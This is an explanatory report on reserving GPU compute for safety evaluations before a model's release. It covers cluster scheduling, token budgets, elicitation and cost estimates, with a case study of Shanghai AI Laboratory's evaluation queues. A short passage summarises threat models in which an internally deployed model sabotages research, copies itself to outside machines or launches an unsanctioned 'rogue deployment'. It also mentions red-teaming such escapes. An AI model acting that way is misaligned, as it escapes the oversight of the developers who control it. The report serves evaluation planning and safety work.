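# Reserving compute for safety evaluation before release without delaying training runs

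## What it means to reserve compute for safety evaluation

Reserving compute for safety evaluation means setting aside a stated number of AI chips for a stated period, called an evaluation window, to test a model for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Compute is processing capacity, mostly that of graphics processing units (GPUs). Its unit here is the GPU-hour, which is one chip used for one hour. Tests of general quality, such as how well a model translates, also use GPU-hours but do not count as safety evaluation.

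Safety evaluations use chips that developers also want for training. Reserved chips are unavailable for training both while they run tests and while they sit idle beforehand. Whether reserving time for evaluation slows training depends on when in a model's development the evaluation happens, how the developer divides its machines, and whether further training has to wait for the results.

### From pretraining to release

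Developers first pretrain a large language model, teaching it to predict text from a very large dataset, often over weeks or months on thousands of chips. During the run, the training software saves copies of the model called checkpoints. The run can restart from a checkpoint after a fault, and testers can examine checkpoints while training continues. The model then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Many developers then let their own staff and systems use the model, a stage called internal deployment, before releasing it to the public.

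Safety evaluation can happen at any of these points. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Microsoft's policy calls for a quick "leading indicator" assessment during pretraining, after pretraining and again before deployment, with a deeper assessment only for models that have frontier capabilities. Meta tests a first checkpoint. Google DeepMind may run tests at the end of a pretraining or post-training run. OpenAI's policy covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as internal-only agents that go substantially beyond earlier systems.

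Developers usually run a series of light automated checks, followed by one or more heavy evaluations. The heavy ones include elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. Testers may fine-tune the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, connect it to tools and refine their prompts, because someone who stole the model or a determined user could do the same. A full safety evaluation can therefore include small training jobs, so the cluster has to do more than run the model to answer questions.

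### Why the window moves earlier

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. It therefore argued against training a model, using it internally for months and testing it only in the last weeks before release. Crash tests suit cars because a car endangers people once customers drive it. METR described three ways an unreleased model could cause harm. Someone may steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Employees may secretly misuse it. The model itself may also pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside machines, and this could happen even during training.

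METR concluded that developers should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It called testing before release likely necessary but insufficient. It did not consider earlier testing a full remedy either. Testing does not prevent theft of a model's weights, and halting a training run does not remove that risk, because the weights already exist. METR recommended better security to address theft and better monitoring to address misbehaving agents.

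The argument is stronger the more developers use unreleased models, and such use has grown. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of model inference a day at public prices. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a press summary of an OpenAI policy text from November 2026, staff can give a model access to the wider internet, code repositories and internal infrastructure once it is deployed internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents in internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents plausibly could have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which several agents work on their own without any human knowing, and plausibly had a motive to do so.

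Companies have only partly put this into practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies its risk assessment to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November 2026, proposing that US law require a risk assessment before each new training run, before internal use, and before release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

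Safety evaluation is harder to schedule before internal deployment than between internal deployment and release, because it delays access for the developer's own researchers as well as for customers. If training continues after the evaluation, the developer also has to test again, because the released model will differ from the one it tested.

### GPU-hours, calendar days and staff time

An evaluation consumes GPU-hours, calendar days and staff time, and a developer can guarantee any one of them while running short of another.

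A reservation of 2,400 GPU-hours could be 100 chips for one day or ten chips for ten days, but these are interchangeable only if the test splits into independent parts, such as a list of a thousand short questions. If a model works on a single task for eight hours and each step depends on the one before, extra chips let testers run more copies at once, but no copy finishes sooner. A large allocation of chips in the last week therefore does not make up for a lost month of testing. The number of GPU-hours needed varies greatly with the kind of evaluation. Safeguards around the test also use compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with wide variation between workloads.

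Setting a date for the evaluation doesn't by itself secure the compute, and a team without a reservation may spend the week in a queue. A late checkpoint also shortens the evaluation, even if enough chips are ready. If a team books the first week of March and the checkpoint arrives three days late, it loses three days of that week.

Safety evaluation also needs staff time, which a cluster cannot supply. Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* describes a red-teamer (a tester who plays the attacker) who spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how an "evil Claude" might launch a rogue deployment there. More GPUs would hardly have shortened that work. Some biological evaluations need specialists to write questions and judge long answers. Engineers can be the bottleneck too. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI kept many workloads involving its Astra model paused until staff had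 moved them to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first, but even that work had to wait for the engineering.

### How a shared cluster allots machines

A cluster is a set of machines, or nodes, joined by a fast network. In AI clusters, a node often holds eight GPUs. Users submit jobs, each with a number of nodes and a time limit, to a program called a scheduler, which queues the jobs and starts them as nodes become free. Frontier developers publish little about their schedulers, though Meta has published more than most. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta research clusters of about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs that run Slurm, a scheduler widely used in scientific computing.

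Each project at Meta has a quota, which caps the GPUs it may hold at once. Within the quotas, the scheduler ranks jobs by a priority score that depends on the project's allocation, the job's age in the queue and other factors. Some sites also favour groups that have used the cluster little recently, as NCSA's *Prioritization, Reservations, and Node Sharing* explains for a university system in Illinois. That would move an evaluation team that tests once a quarter up the queue, but high priority does not free a node that another job occupies. Kokolis and colleagues describe Meta's clusters as "fully loaded", with average utilisation of 83% and 85%. The tasks in a large job must also all start together, a rule called gang scheduling, so a test that needs 100 nodes waits until 100 are free at the same time.

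A reservation sets aside compute for safety evaluation on a fixed date. In Slurm, it specifies certain nodes, a start, an end and the people who may use them. The *Advanced Resource Reservation Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, explains that the scheduler lets other jobs onto those nodes beforehand only if they can finish before the reservation starts. However, only administrators can create or change a reservation, and they can place a maintenance reservation over an existing one. They cannot delete a reservation while jobs are running in it, but otherwise the evaluation window depends on whether whoever instructs them is willing to protect it.

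Reservations also leave nodes idle, because the nodes empty out before the reserved job arrives. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) measures this effect by replaying real job records in a simulator. At 18:00, the scheduler received notice that a pretraining job would arrive at 22:00 and began holding more than 1,200 nodes for it. The share of the cluster's nodes in use fell from 0.9 to below 0.5. The reserved job was for training, but nodes would empty in the same way before an evaluation of that size.

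Backfill reduces the loss by starting a lower-priority job in the gap if the scheduler forecasts that this won't delay the start of any higher-priority job. The forecast relies on time limits, so SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide* warns that backfill works well only if users set reasonably accurate limits. For example, a job that needs eight hours may miss a ten-hour gap if its user requests twelve.

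In preemption, the scheduler stops a running job and gives its nodes to one of higher priority. SchedMD's *Preemption* lists settings that cancel the stopped job, return it to the queue, or suspend it so that it can resume later. At Meta, a job could be preempted once it had run for two hours. A job that uses spare machines and that the scheduler may stop at any time is called a best-effort job, or a spot job in cloud services and in schedulers such as *GFS* (2025).

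### Ten machines and three jobs

An invented example can be used to compare the rules. A cluster has ten machines, and a training run is using six of them until hour 10. At hour 0, a safety evaluation joins the queue. It is set to run on eight machines for four hours (32 machine-hours), but it can also run on four machines for eight hours. A lower-priority research experiment is next in the queue and needs four machines for eight hours. The training run and the experiment each save a checkpoint at hour 5, and restarting takes no time.

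| Rule | Evaluation runs | Experiment ends | Training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict queue | Hours 10–14 | Hour 22 | Hour 10 |
| Backfill | Hours 10–14 | Hour 8 | Hour 10 |
| Four machines reserved from hour 6 | Hours 6–14 | Hour 18 | Hour 10 |
| Same reservation, experiment as best-effort job | Hours 6–14 | Hour 13 | Hour 10 |
| Evaluation preempts both jobs at hour 6 | Hours 6–10 | Hour 13 | Hour 15 |

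A strict queue leaves four machines idle for ten hours because the experiment cannot start before the evaluation. Backfill lets the experiment run first, since it will finish by hour 8 and the evaluation cannot start before hour 10. If the experiment needed twelve hours, the scheduler would hold it back to avoid delaying the evaluation.

Now suppose that outside testers arrive at hour 6. Reserving the four free machines lets them begin on time without delaying the training run. But the experiment would run past hour 6, so the scheduler does not start it until the training run ends. If the experiment is a best-effort job, it can start immediately, stop at hour 6, and resume from its checkpoint at hour 10, repeating one hour of work.

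In the last row, the evaluation gets all eight machines at hour 6. Four come from the experiment and four from the training run, but the other two training machines cannot continue without those four. Training on many chips is usually synchronous, meaning all of them must finish each step before any can start the next. The run stops for four hours and then repeats an hour of work, so it ends five hours late. The evaluation finishes four hours earlier than it would have on four machines.

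### Three ways to delay training

The example contains two kinds of delay. In the last row, the evaluation takes chips from the training run itself. This kind is more visible and often easier to avoid, as reserving free machines shows. At full scale, the effects of stopping a run include lost work and restart time on thousands of chips.

A developer can also leave the current run alone and evaluate a model on chips taken from the experiments that prepare the next run. Such experiments use a large share of a developer's compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased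 models and other research. The estimates have wide margins and cover only three companies.

With OpenAI's 2024 proportions, an evaluation programme that used 1% of research compute would equal about a tenth of the compute for final training runs, but only about 1.1% of the rest. Taking the compute from across the experiments therefore looks like a small cut. Whether it delays the next model depends on which experiments are postponed. Postponing an experiment whose results are needed to design the next run delays the start of that run, while postponing a side project may not.

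The remaining kind of delay occurs when training must wait for a result. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. UA.News reported that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen safeguards. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for part of the delay, but by no means all. Reserving chips shortens this kind of wait only when a shortage of chips is holding up the tests. If the developer instead lacks a safeguard, a secure place to run the test or people to judge the result, training may have to wait even though every machine it needs is free.

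## How much compute a safety evaluation needs

The GPU-hours a developer must reserve for a safety evaluation depend mainly on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads and writes during the test. Testers usually cap the tokens a model may use in one attempt at a task. The cap limits the compute needed, but it can also lower the score, because a model that fails within one million tokens may succeed within ten million.

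### Scores at small and large budgets

In June 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. They also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total number of models from six to 12.

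Each model worked as an agent, reasoning and acting in a loop, with programming tools when the task required them. When the record of its work grew past 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. Every model made five attempts at each task with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five in which it learned only that its answer had been saved. An attempt ended when the tokens ran out, when a second model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent, or, if the model was receiving feedback, at the first fully correct answer.

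The researchers compared the scores at these large budgets with those the same runs had reached at a typical published budget. Where publishers gave only a time limit or a maximum number of turns, the researchers estimated the equivalent number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
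| TerminalBench 2.0 | Command-line work | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medicine | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software engineering are small partly because testers already allow large budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between one million and ten million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the typical 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it is based on 12 tasks and has a margin of error of 11 points.

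On both cybersecurity benchmarks, most models kept improving as they used more tokens. The first has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent breaks into a system to find a hidden string. All ten models tested on it were still improving at 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and three of the five models tested on it were still improving at 100 million tokens.

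Newer models generally improved by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, but they did not always need fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones mostly kept improving, so a budget that was ample for one generation can be too small for the next.

Published evaluations often omit the limits under which a model was tested. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on the five main benchmarks, including developers' model documentation. Of these, 42 (69%) did not state a token budget, 47 (77%) a time limit, and 57 (93%) a cost limit. More than half did not say how many attempts the model made at each task. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a model did poorly because it was weak or because the test was too short, and a team planning an evaluation window cannot use the source to estimate how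 much compute to book.

### Elicitation and why small budgets understate danger

Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do. Testers do this by allowing more tokens and repeated attempts, as well as through fine-tuning, tools and better prompts. An attacker will not stop at the testers' token limit, so a test with a low limit can miss what the attacker could get from the model.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, illustrates the risk with a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at two million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase could move a model across a threshold for dangerous capability. In AISI's own tests, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

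A fixed token budget also understates what agents can do on long tasks, because it runs out on the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. When the budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly two hours to 14.

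In AISI's data, a task that takes a human twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI had earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If both patterns held, tokens per attempt in future evaluation windows would have to grow three- to sixfold a year to keep up with the longer tasks. But the data vary widely around the first pattern, and AISI expects that more efficient models may change it.

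Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that budgets mattered less in METR's data. Limiting an agent's spending to a fraction of what a person would cost hardly slowed the growth in the length of tasks that models complete. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because a limit tied to human cost rises with the length of the task, while AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens did not. Testers could therefore save compute by giving short tasks smaller budgets than long ones.

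The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, and lists adapting the compute available during a test as an example. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers report about elicitation for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods. The institute found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, though they may have done such work without publishing it.

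### What carries over to safety evaluation

Most of the benchmarks in the June study measure general capability. Only the two cybersecurity sets directly test for a dangerous capability, and their scores also kept improving most clearly with extra tokens. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. Agents can do this in tests of hacking or automated AI research. On a written test of biological knowledge, extra tokens may help little, as on HealthBench, and a large token budget would then be wasted.

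Tests for harmful behaviour need a different allocation of compute. They measure how often a model does something, such as deceiving its user, so the number of attempts matters more than the length of each. To conclude with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts without seeing it. Tests of safeguards depend heavily on the persistence and skill of the people attacking the safeguards, which extra tokens can only partly replace.

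### From tokens to GPU-hours

A planner can turn a test design into a reservation with one formula:

**GPU-hours = tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt ÷ (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600)**

An illustrative set of 500 tasks, with ten attempts at each and ten million tokens per attempt, uses 50 billion tokens. If each GPU processes 500 tokens a second, that takes about 27,800 GPU-hours. The total is large but realistic. In the June study, each model would have used about 55 billion tokens on the five main benchmarks if every attempt had run to its limit. Most attempts stopped earlier, often because the model had begun to repeat itself.

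A developer usually tests more than one version of a model. These may include several checkpoints, a copy that does not refuse harmful requests, and the release candidate with different safeguards. Testing ten such versions would take about 278,000 GPU-hours, or about 300,000 with a margin for failed runs.

Speed is the least certain number in the formula. It depends on the chip, the size of the model and the mix of input and output tokens. A GPU processes input tokens far faster than it generates output tokens, and an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step. The speed and the token count must therefore refer to the same mix.

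A rough check against prices suggests that 500 tokens a second is a cautious figure. At that speed, an attempt of 50 million tokens takes 27.8 GPU-hours. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, values an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip at $2.50, so the attempt would cost about $69. AISI paid around $10 on average, and always less than $60, for attempts with a 50-million-token limit, though some of them presumably ended early. At 2,000 tokens a second, the 50-billion-token set would need only 6,900 GPU-hours.

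The formula covers only the tested model's inference. Fine-tuning for elicitation, a second model that grades the answers, and monitoring all need additional compute. Some tests also give the agent its own GPUs. In MLE-Bench, which OpenAI has used to test for AI self-improvement, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and trains models for 24 hours in each. According to Hugging Face, one pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours, excluding the agent's own inference.

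### How short the window can be

The window cannot be shorter than the largest of these:

- the GPU-hours divided by the number of GPUs
- the longest single attempt
- the human work, such as expert grading or red-teaming

The 27,800 GPU-hours take 278 hours, or nearly 12 days, on 100 GPUs and about 28 hours on 1,000. But if one agent run lasts 72 hours, the window lasts at least 72 hours on any number of chips, so adding GPUs beyond about 386 doesn't reduce that minimum. If specialists need three weeks, 55 GPUs can finish the inference in about the same time, provided that people and machines can work in parallel. If the specialists can start grading only after the last run has finished, their time adds to the total.

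The real window is usually somewhat longer than the limit because a long attempt may start late. Starting the longest attempts first reduces the extra time. Outside testers may also face rate limits on their requests to the model, so the number of GPUs serving it may make no difference to them.

Splitting one long attempt into ten shorter ones that run in parallel can fit an evaluation into a shorter window, but it can also hide the capability the test is meant to find. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same total number of tokens, counting the ten short attempts as a success if at least one succeeded. Splitting raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On the two software benchmarks and FrontierMath, the rate rose by only three to six points, and only when the total budget was large enough for each short attempt to make progress.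 GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

### What evaluations cost in 2026

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has published unusually full figures for a test of this length. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open mathematical conjectures, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours of working time. This is a test of mathematical ability rather than a safety evaluation, but its long agent runs make similar demands on a cluster. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, resolved two conjectures, and the other models resolved none.

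The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000. Further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, brought the number of resolved conjectures to five and the total cost to over $220,000. Successful attempts took between five and 84 hours. The longest cost $1,384, so it would have exceeded the standard limits on both time and spending.

Because Astra was unreleased and had no published price, the project's testing software priced its tokens at an older model's rates. The actual price was about twice as high, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 spent $545 to $572. The scores were later corrected. A developer deciding how much compute to reserve for evaluation before release can avoid this problem by setting limits in tokens or GPU-hours.

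Other published costs vary with what the agent does. The Decoder reports that METR allowed even more per attempt when it asked six models to speed up an already highly optimised program. The figures below cover different units, so they can't be used to rank the tests by price.

| Evaluation | What the figure covers | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber tasks | One attempt, up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most | AISI |
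| Irregular cyber tasks | One attempt, up to 1,000 turns | Under $1 to $20 for most, near $100 for a few | AISI |
| FrontierMath Erdős | One attempt | Limit of $300 or 72 hours | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| METR's optimisation task | One run | Limit of $10,000 | The Decoder |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | One pass through seven tasks | 56 to 336 H100-hours | Hugging Face |
| MLE-Bench | One pass through 75 competitions | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
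| PaperBench (replicating AI papers) | One agent, 20 papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |

These modest sums become large when tests are repeated. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model. Eight runs of PaperBench cost about $76,000. Testers need to repeat tests because agents are inconsistent. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs.

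### Whether cheap tests can come first

A developer could save much of this compute by running short tests early and the full set only if they give cause for concern. Microsoft's policy takes a similar approach, with a quick assessment before a deeper one. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the compute for older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the reduction was only 2 to 3.5 times. A safety evaluation, however, has to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a shortened test can rank models correctly while underestimating all of them.

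Testing with a small token budget can show that a model has a capability, but it is much less reliable for ruling one out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of AISI's narrow cyber tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so testers didn't need a larger budget to establish that the models could do those tasks. However, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A screening test at 10 million would therefore have recorded no completions even for models capable of finishing, although partial credit for the 32 steps might have given some warning.

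Testers could instead extrapolate from short runs. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose 100 attempts produce five successes within two million tokens and five more by four million. Extending that trend to 50 million tokens gives a forecast success rate of about 28%, from 8% of the tokens that full runs might use. But with so few successes, sampling error alone gives the forecast a range of about 8% to 48%, so it can't show whether the model exceeds a threshold for concern of, say, 20%.

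The line may also flatten at larger budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but that at larger budgets each tenfold increase brought the same improvement or less. If the gains shrink, a straight line would overestimate the model's capability, which is the safer error. But the slope differs between models, and one fitted to an older model may be too shallow for its successor and so underestimate it. AISI is working on such forecasts and still lists their reliability as an open question.

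Testers need some long runs to calibrate the short ones. They can work out from a long run what it would have scored under a smaller budget, but they can't work out from a short run what it would have scored under a larger one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gives an example from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing from a larger budget, but its run had a low limit from the start, so the result could not show what more tokens would have done.

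AISI looks for a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. METR (2026) notes that a score taken at this plateau is not clearly defined if scores keep rising with compute. In that case, testers must set the limit by another standard, such as what a well-funded attacker would spend, and report the score as a lower bound.

Short tests can justify running a full evaluation earlier, but a low score on them is a weak reason to cancel it. A developer can run a sample of the hardest tasks with a large compute budget and free the remaining machines if the scores have clearly levelled off. It has to reserve those machines before it knows the results of the short tests so that it can still run the full set of tasks before the model's release.

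## Shanghai AI Laboratory's clusters: evaluation jobs queuing behind pretraining

If a developer reserves no machines for evaluation, the tests run on whatever training leaves free. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested its models this way in 2023. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) analyses the laboratory's job records from March to August 2023. The records cover two clusters in the Acme datacenter, Seren with 2,288 Nvidia A100 GPUs and Kalos with 2,416. The laboratory used them to develop language models with between 7 billion and over 123 billion parameters.

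The evaluations in these records tested the general quality of models, such as how well they write code, but a safety evaluation with the same priority would have joined the same queue.

### Many jobs, little GPU time

The laboratory evaluated every checkpoint during pretraining so that researchers could follow the model's progress and pick the best version. Each evaluation covered about 60 datasets, and each dataset ran as a separate job. Evaluation therefore made up most of the GPU jobs in Kalos but used very little of its GPU time.

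| | Evaluation | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPU jobs in Kalos | 92.9% | 3.2% |
| Share of GPU time in Kalos | 0.8% | 94.0% |
| GPUs per job | Usually under 4 | Often over 100 |
| Access to machines | Spare machines, at low priority | Reserved machines |

Seren ran a wider mix of jobs, including fine-tuning and work on models that handle images. Pretraining still used 69.5% of its GPU time, though it made up only 0.9% of the jobs.

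Earlier studies of GPU clusters had found that large jobs wait longest. In Acme, evaluation jobs waited longest, although they were the smallest and shortest. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the laboratory reserving most machines for pretraining, which left a limited number for evaluation. Researchers also tended to submit many evaluation jobs at once.

The study plots the queuing delay of each job type as a curve but reports no averages. Shanghai AI Lab's *AcmeTrace*, a public copy of the records, lists each job's type, GPU count and queuing time in seconds, so anyone can calculate the median wait for evaluation and for pretraining. These medians may differ somewhat from the published curves, because the public files contain 470,497 GPU jobs and the study reports about 684,000.

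### Why such small jobs waited

Evaluation's total demand for compute cannot explain why its jobs waited. Even if every GPU in Kalos had been busy for the whole six months, evaluation's 0.8% share of GPU time would equal only about 19 GPUs working continuously, compared with about 2,270 for pretraining. Doubling the compute for evaluation would have taken less than 1% of pretraining's GPU time.

Evaluation needed many GPUs at once whenever a checkpoint arrived and few or none in between, rather than 19 continuously. If a checkpoint sets off 60 jobs that each need one GPU for four minutes, the batch uses only four GPU-hours, but the wait depends heavily on how many GPUs are free when the jobs arrive.

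| Free GPUs | Average wait | Last job ends after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 13 minutes | 32 minutes |
| None for two hours, then 8 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |

In this invented example, the burst alone causes waits of minutes. Waits reach hours only when no GPUs are free when the batch arrives, which is much more likely for jobs that have low priority and no reserved machines. The same is probably true of Acme, but Hu and colleagues did not measure the two causes separately. Someone could measure them by replaying the public records in a simulator and giving evaluation a higher priority.

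Reserving 19 GPUs for evaluation would not have removed the queue, because a partition sized for average demand can't run a burst of jobs all at once. Reserving 60 GPUs, or 2.5% of Kalos, would let the hypothetical batch start immediately. But if a new checkpoint arrived every six hours, those GPUs would be idle almost 99% of the time unless other jobs could use them between batches.

Preemption could supply GPUs at short notice, but Hu and colleagues consider it unsuitable for large language models because a stopped training job takes a long time to recover. Their objection applies mainly to pretraining. Debugging and other work took the remaining 5.2% of GPU time in Kalos, the equivalent of up to 126 GPUs, and evaluation jobs could have preempted some of that work without interrupting pretraining.

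The clusters also had idle GPUs while evaluation jobs waited, about 30% of the total in the study's power measurements. The evaluation jobs could not necessarily have used them, since some may have been on reserved nodes or held by stalled jobs.

### Four minutes on HumanEval

Evaluation jobs also wasted much of the GPU time they did get. Hu and colleagues recorded GPU activity while a model with 7 billion parameters was being tested on HumanEval, in which the model writes short programs and the testers run them to see whether they work. They reported the shares for the first and last stages and the length of the last stage, 42 seconds. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

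| Stage | Time | Share of job | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the model and preparing the data | About 65 seconds | 29.5% | Largely idle |
| Writing the programs | About 114 seconds | 51.5% | Working |
| Running the programs to check them | 42 seconds | 19.0% | Idle |

The scheduler counts the GPU as occupied for the full 221 seconds, so other jobs wait in the queue even while the GPU is idle. In their conference slides, Hu and colleagues describe half of the job's GPU time as wasted.

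Scoring can take much longer on other tests. For example, the GPU may sit idle for up to 30 minutes while a second model judges the answers through an outside service. If the HumanEval job had needed 30 minutes of scoring, its GPU would have been idle for about 94% of the time.

Hu and colleagues also found that loading speed fell steeply as the number of single-GPU jobs on one node rose from one to eight, because the jobs shared the node's storage connection of 25 gigabits a second. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so loading one copy over that connection takes at least 4.5 seconds, and loading eight at once takes at least 36. Running jobs on more nodes did not slow loading further, so the bottleneck was each node's connection.

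### Separating loading, inference and scoring

The laboratory built a trial coordinator, a program that sits between the scheduler and the evaluation software and reduces the waste in three ways.

First, the coordinator loads the model once per node. It gets a list of available nodes from the scheduler and sends each one a small preparatory job, which copies the model from remote storage into the node's main memory. The evaluation jobs then load the model from there over the node's much faster internal connection. There is room for the copy because the clusters used less than half of their main memory. The coordinator deletes the copy when the evaluation ends.

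Second, it moves scoring off the GPU. Once the model has produced its answers, the job writes them to a file and releases its GPU. A separate job then reads the file and calculates the score on CPUs. The answers are mostly text, so saving them takes little time, and Acme's CPUs had capacity to spare.

Third, the coordinator balances the work across GPUs. The laboratory knew from experience roughly how long each dataset takes, so the coordinator can combine short datasets into one job, which loads the model only once, and split long ones so that no GPU runs long after the others finish. It also starts early on datasets that are slow to score.

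The order in which datasets run can affect when the results are ready. For example, one GPU might have to process three datasets. Dataset A needs two minutes of inference and 30 minutes of scoring, while B and C each need ten minutes of inference and no scoring. If the GPU sits idle during scoring, the whole job takes 52 minutes. Moving the scoring to other processors frees the GPU after 22 minutes, but if A runs last, its score still takes until minute 52. If A runs first, its scoring overlaps with the inference for B and C, and all the results are ready after 32 minutes.

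Hu and colleagues tested the coordinator by evaluating a 7-billion-parameter model on 63 datasets. They measured the makespan, the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last, and compared it with that of the old method, which ran each dataset as a separate job. The coordinator reduced the makespan by a factor of 1.3 on one node with eight GPUs and by a factor of 1.8 on four nodes.

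The study does not explain why the gain was larger on four nodes, but balancing the work across GPUs probably contributed. With 63 datasets on 32 GPUs, each GPU handles only about two, so one long dataset can delay the final result while most GPUs are idle. On one node, each GPU handles about eight, so long and short datasets are more likely to even out. The study reports only the combined gain from all three changes, so the contribution of each is unknown.

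The test also started with a fixed number of nodes, so it measured how much faster an evaluation finishes once it has machines, but not how much less time evaluation jobs spent waiting for them in the busy clusters. Shorter jobs should reduce the queue because each GPU becomes free sooner, but they do not help a batch that arrives when pretraining is using every GPU.

### What changes with long safety evaluations

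Evaluation jobs waited in Acme because of a scheduling policy that any developer could adopt for any kind of test. The savings within each job depend much more on the type of test.

Loading takes up a large share of each job's time only because the jobs are short. If an agent works on a hacking task for ten hours, 65 seconds of loading is about 0.2% of the run. A larger model takes longer to load, but the share would usually remain small.

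In agentic tests, the GPU may instead sit idle while the agent waits for a command's output. These pauses occur throughout the run, and the coordinator's method of saving all the answers and scoring them later cannot remove them, because the model needs each output to continue. Testers can let many agents share the same GPUs, so that the model works on one agent's next step while another waits for a program to finish. They can still move final scoring elsewhere, particularly if human experts grade the answers.

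Balancing still works for long evaluations made up of many separate tasks, but not within a single attempt. Running times are also harder to predict because an agent may solve a task quickly or keep trying until it reaches its limit.

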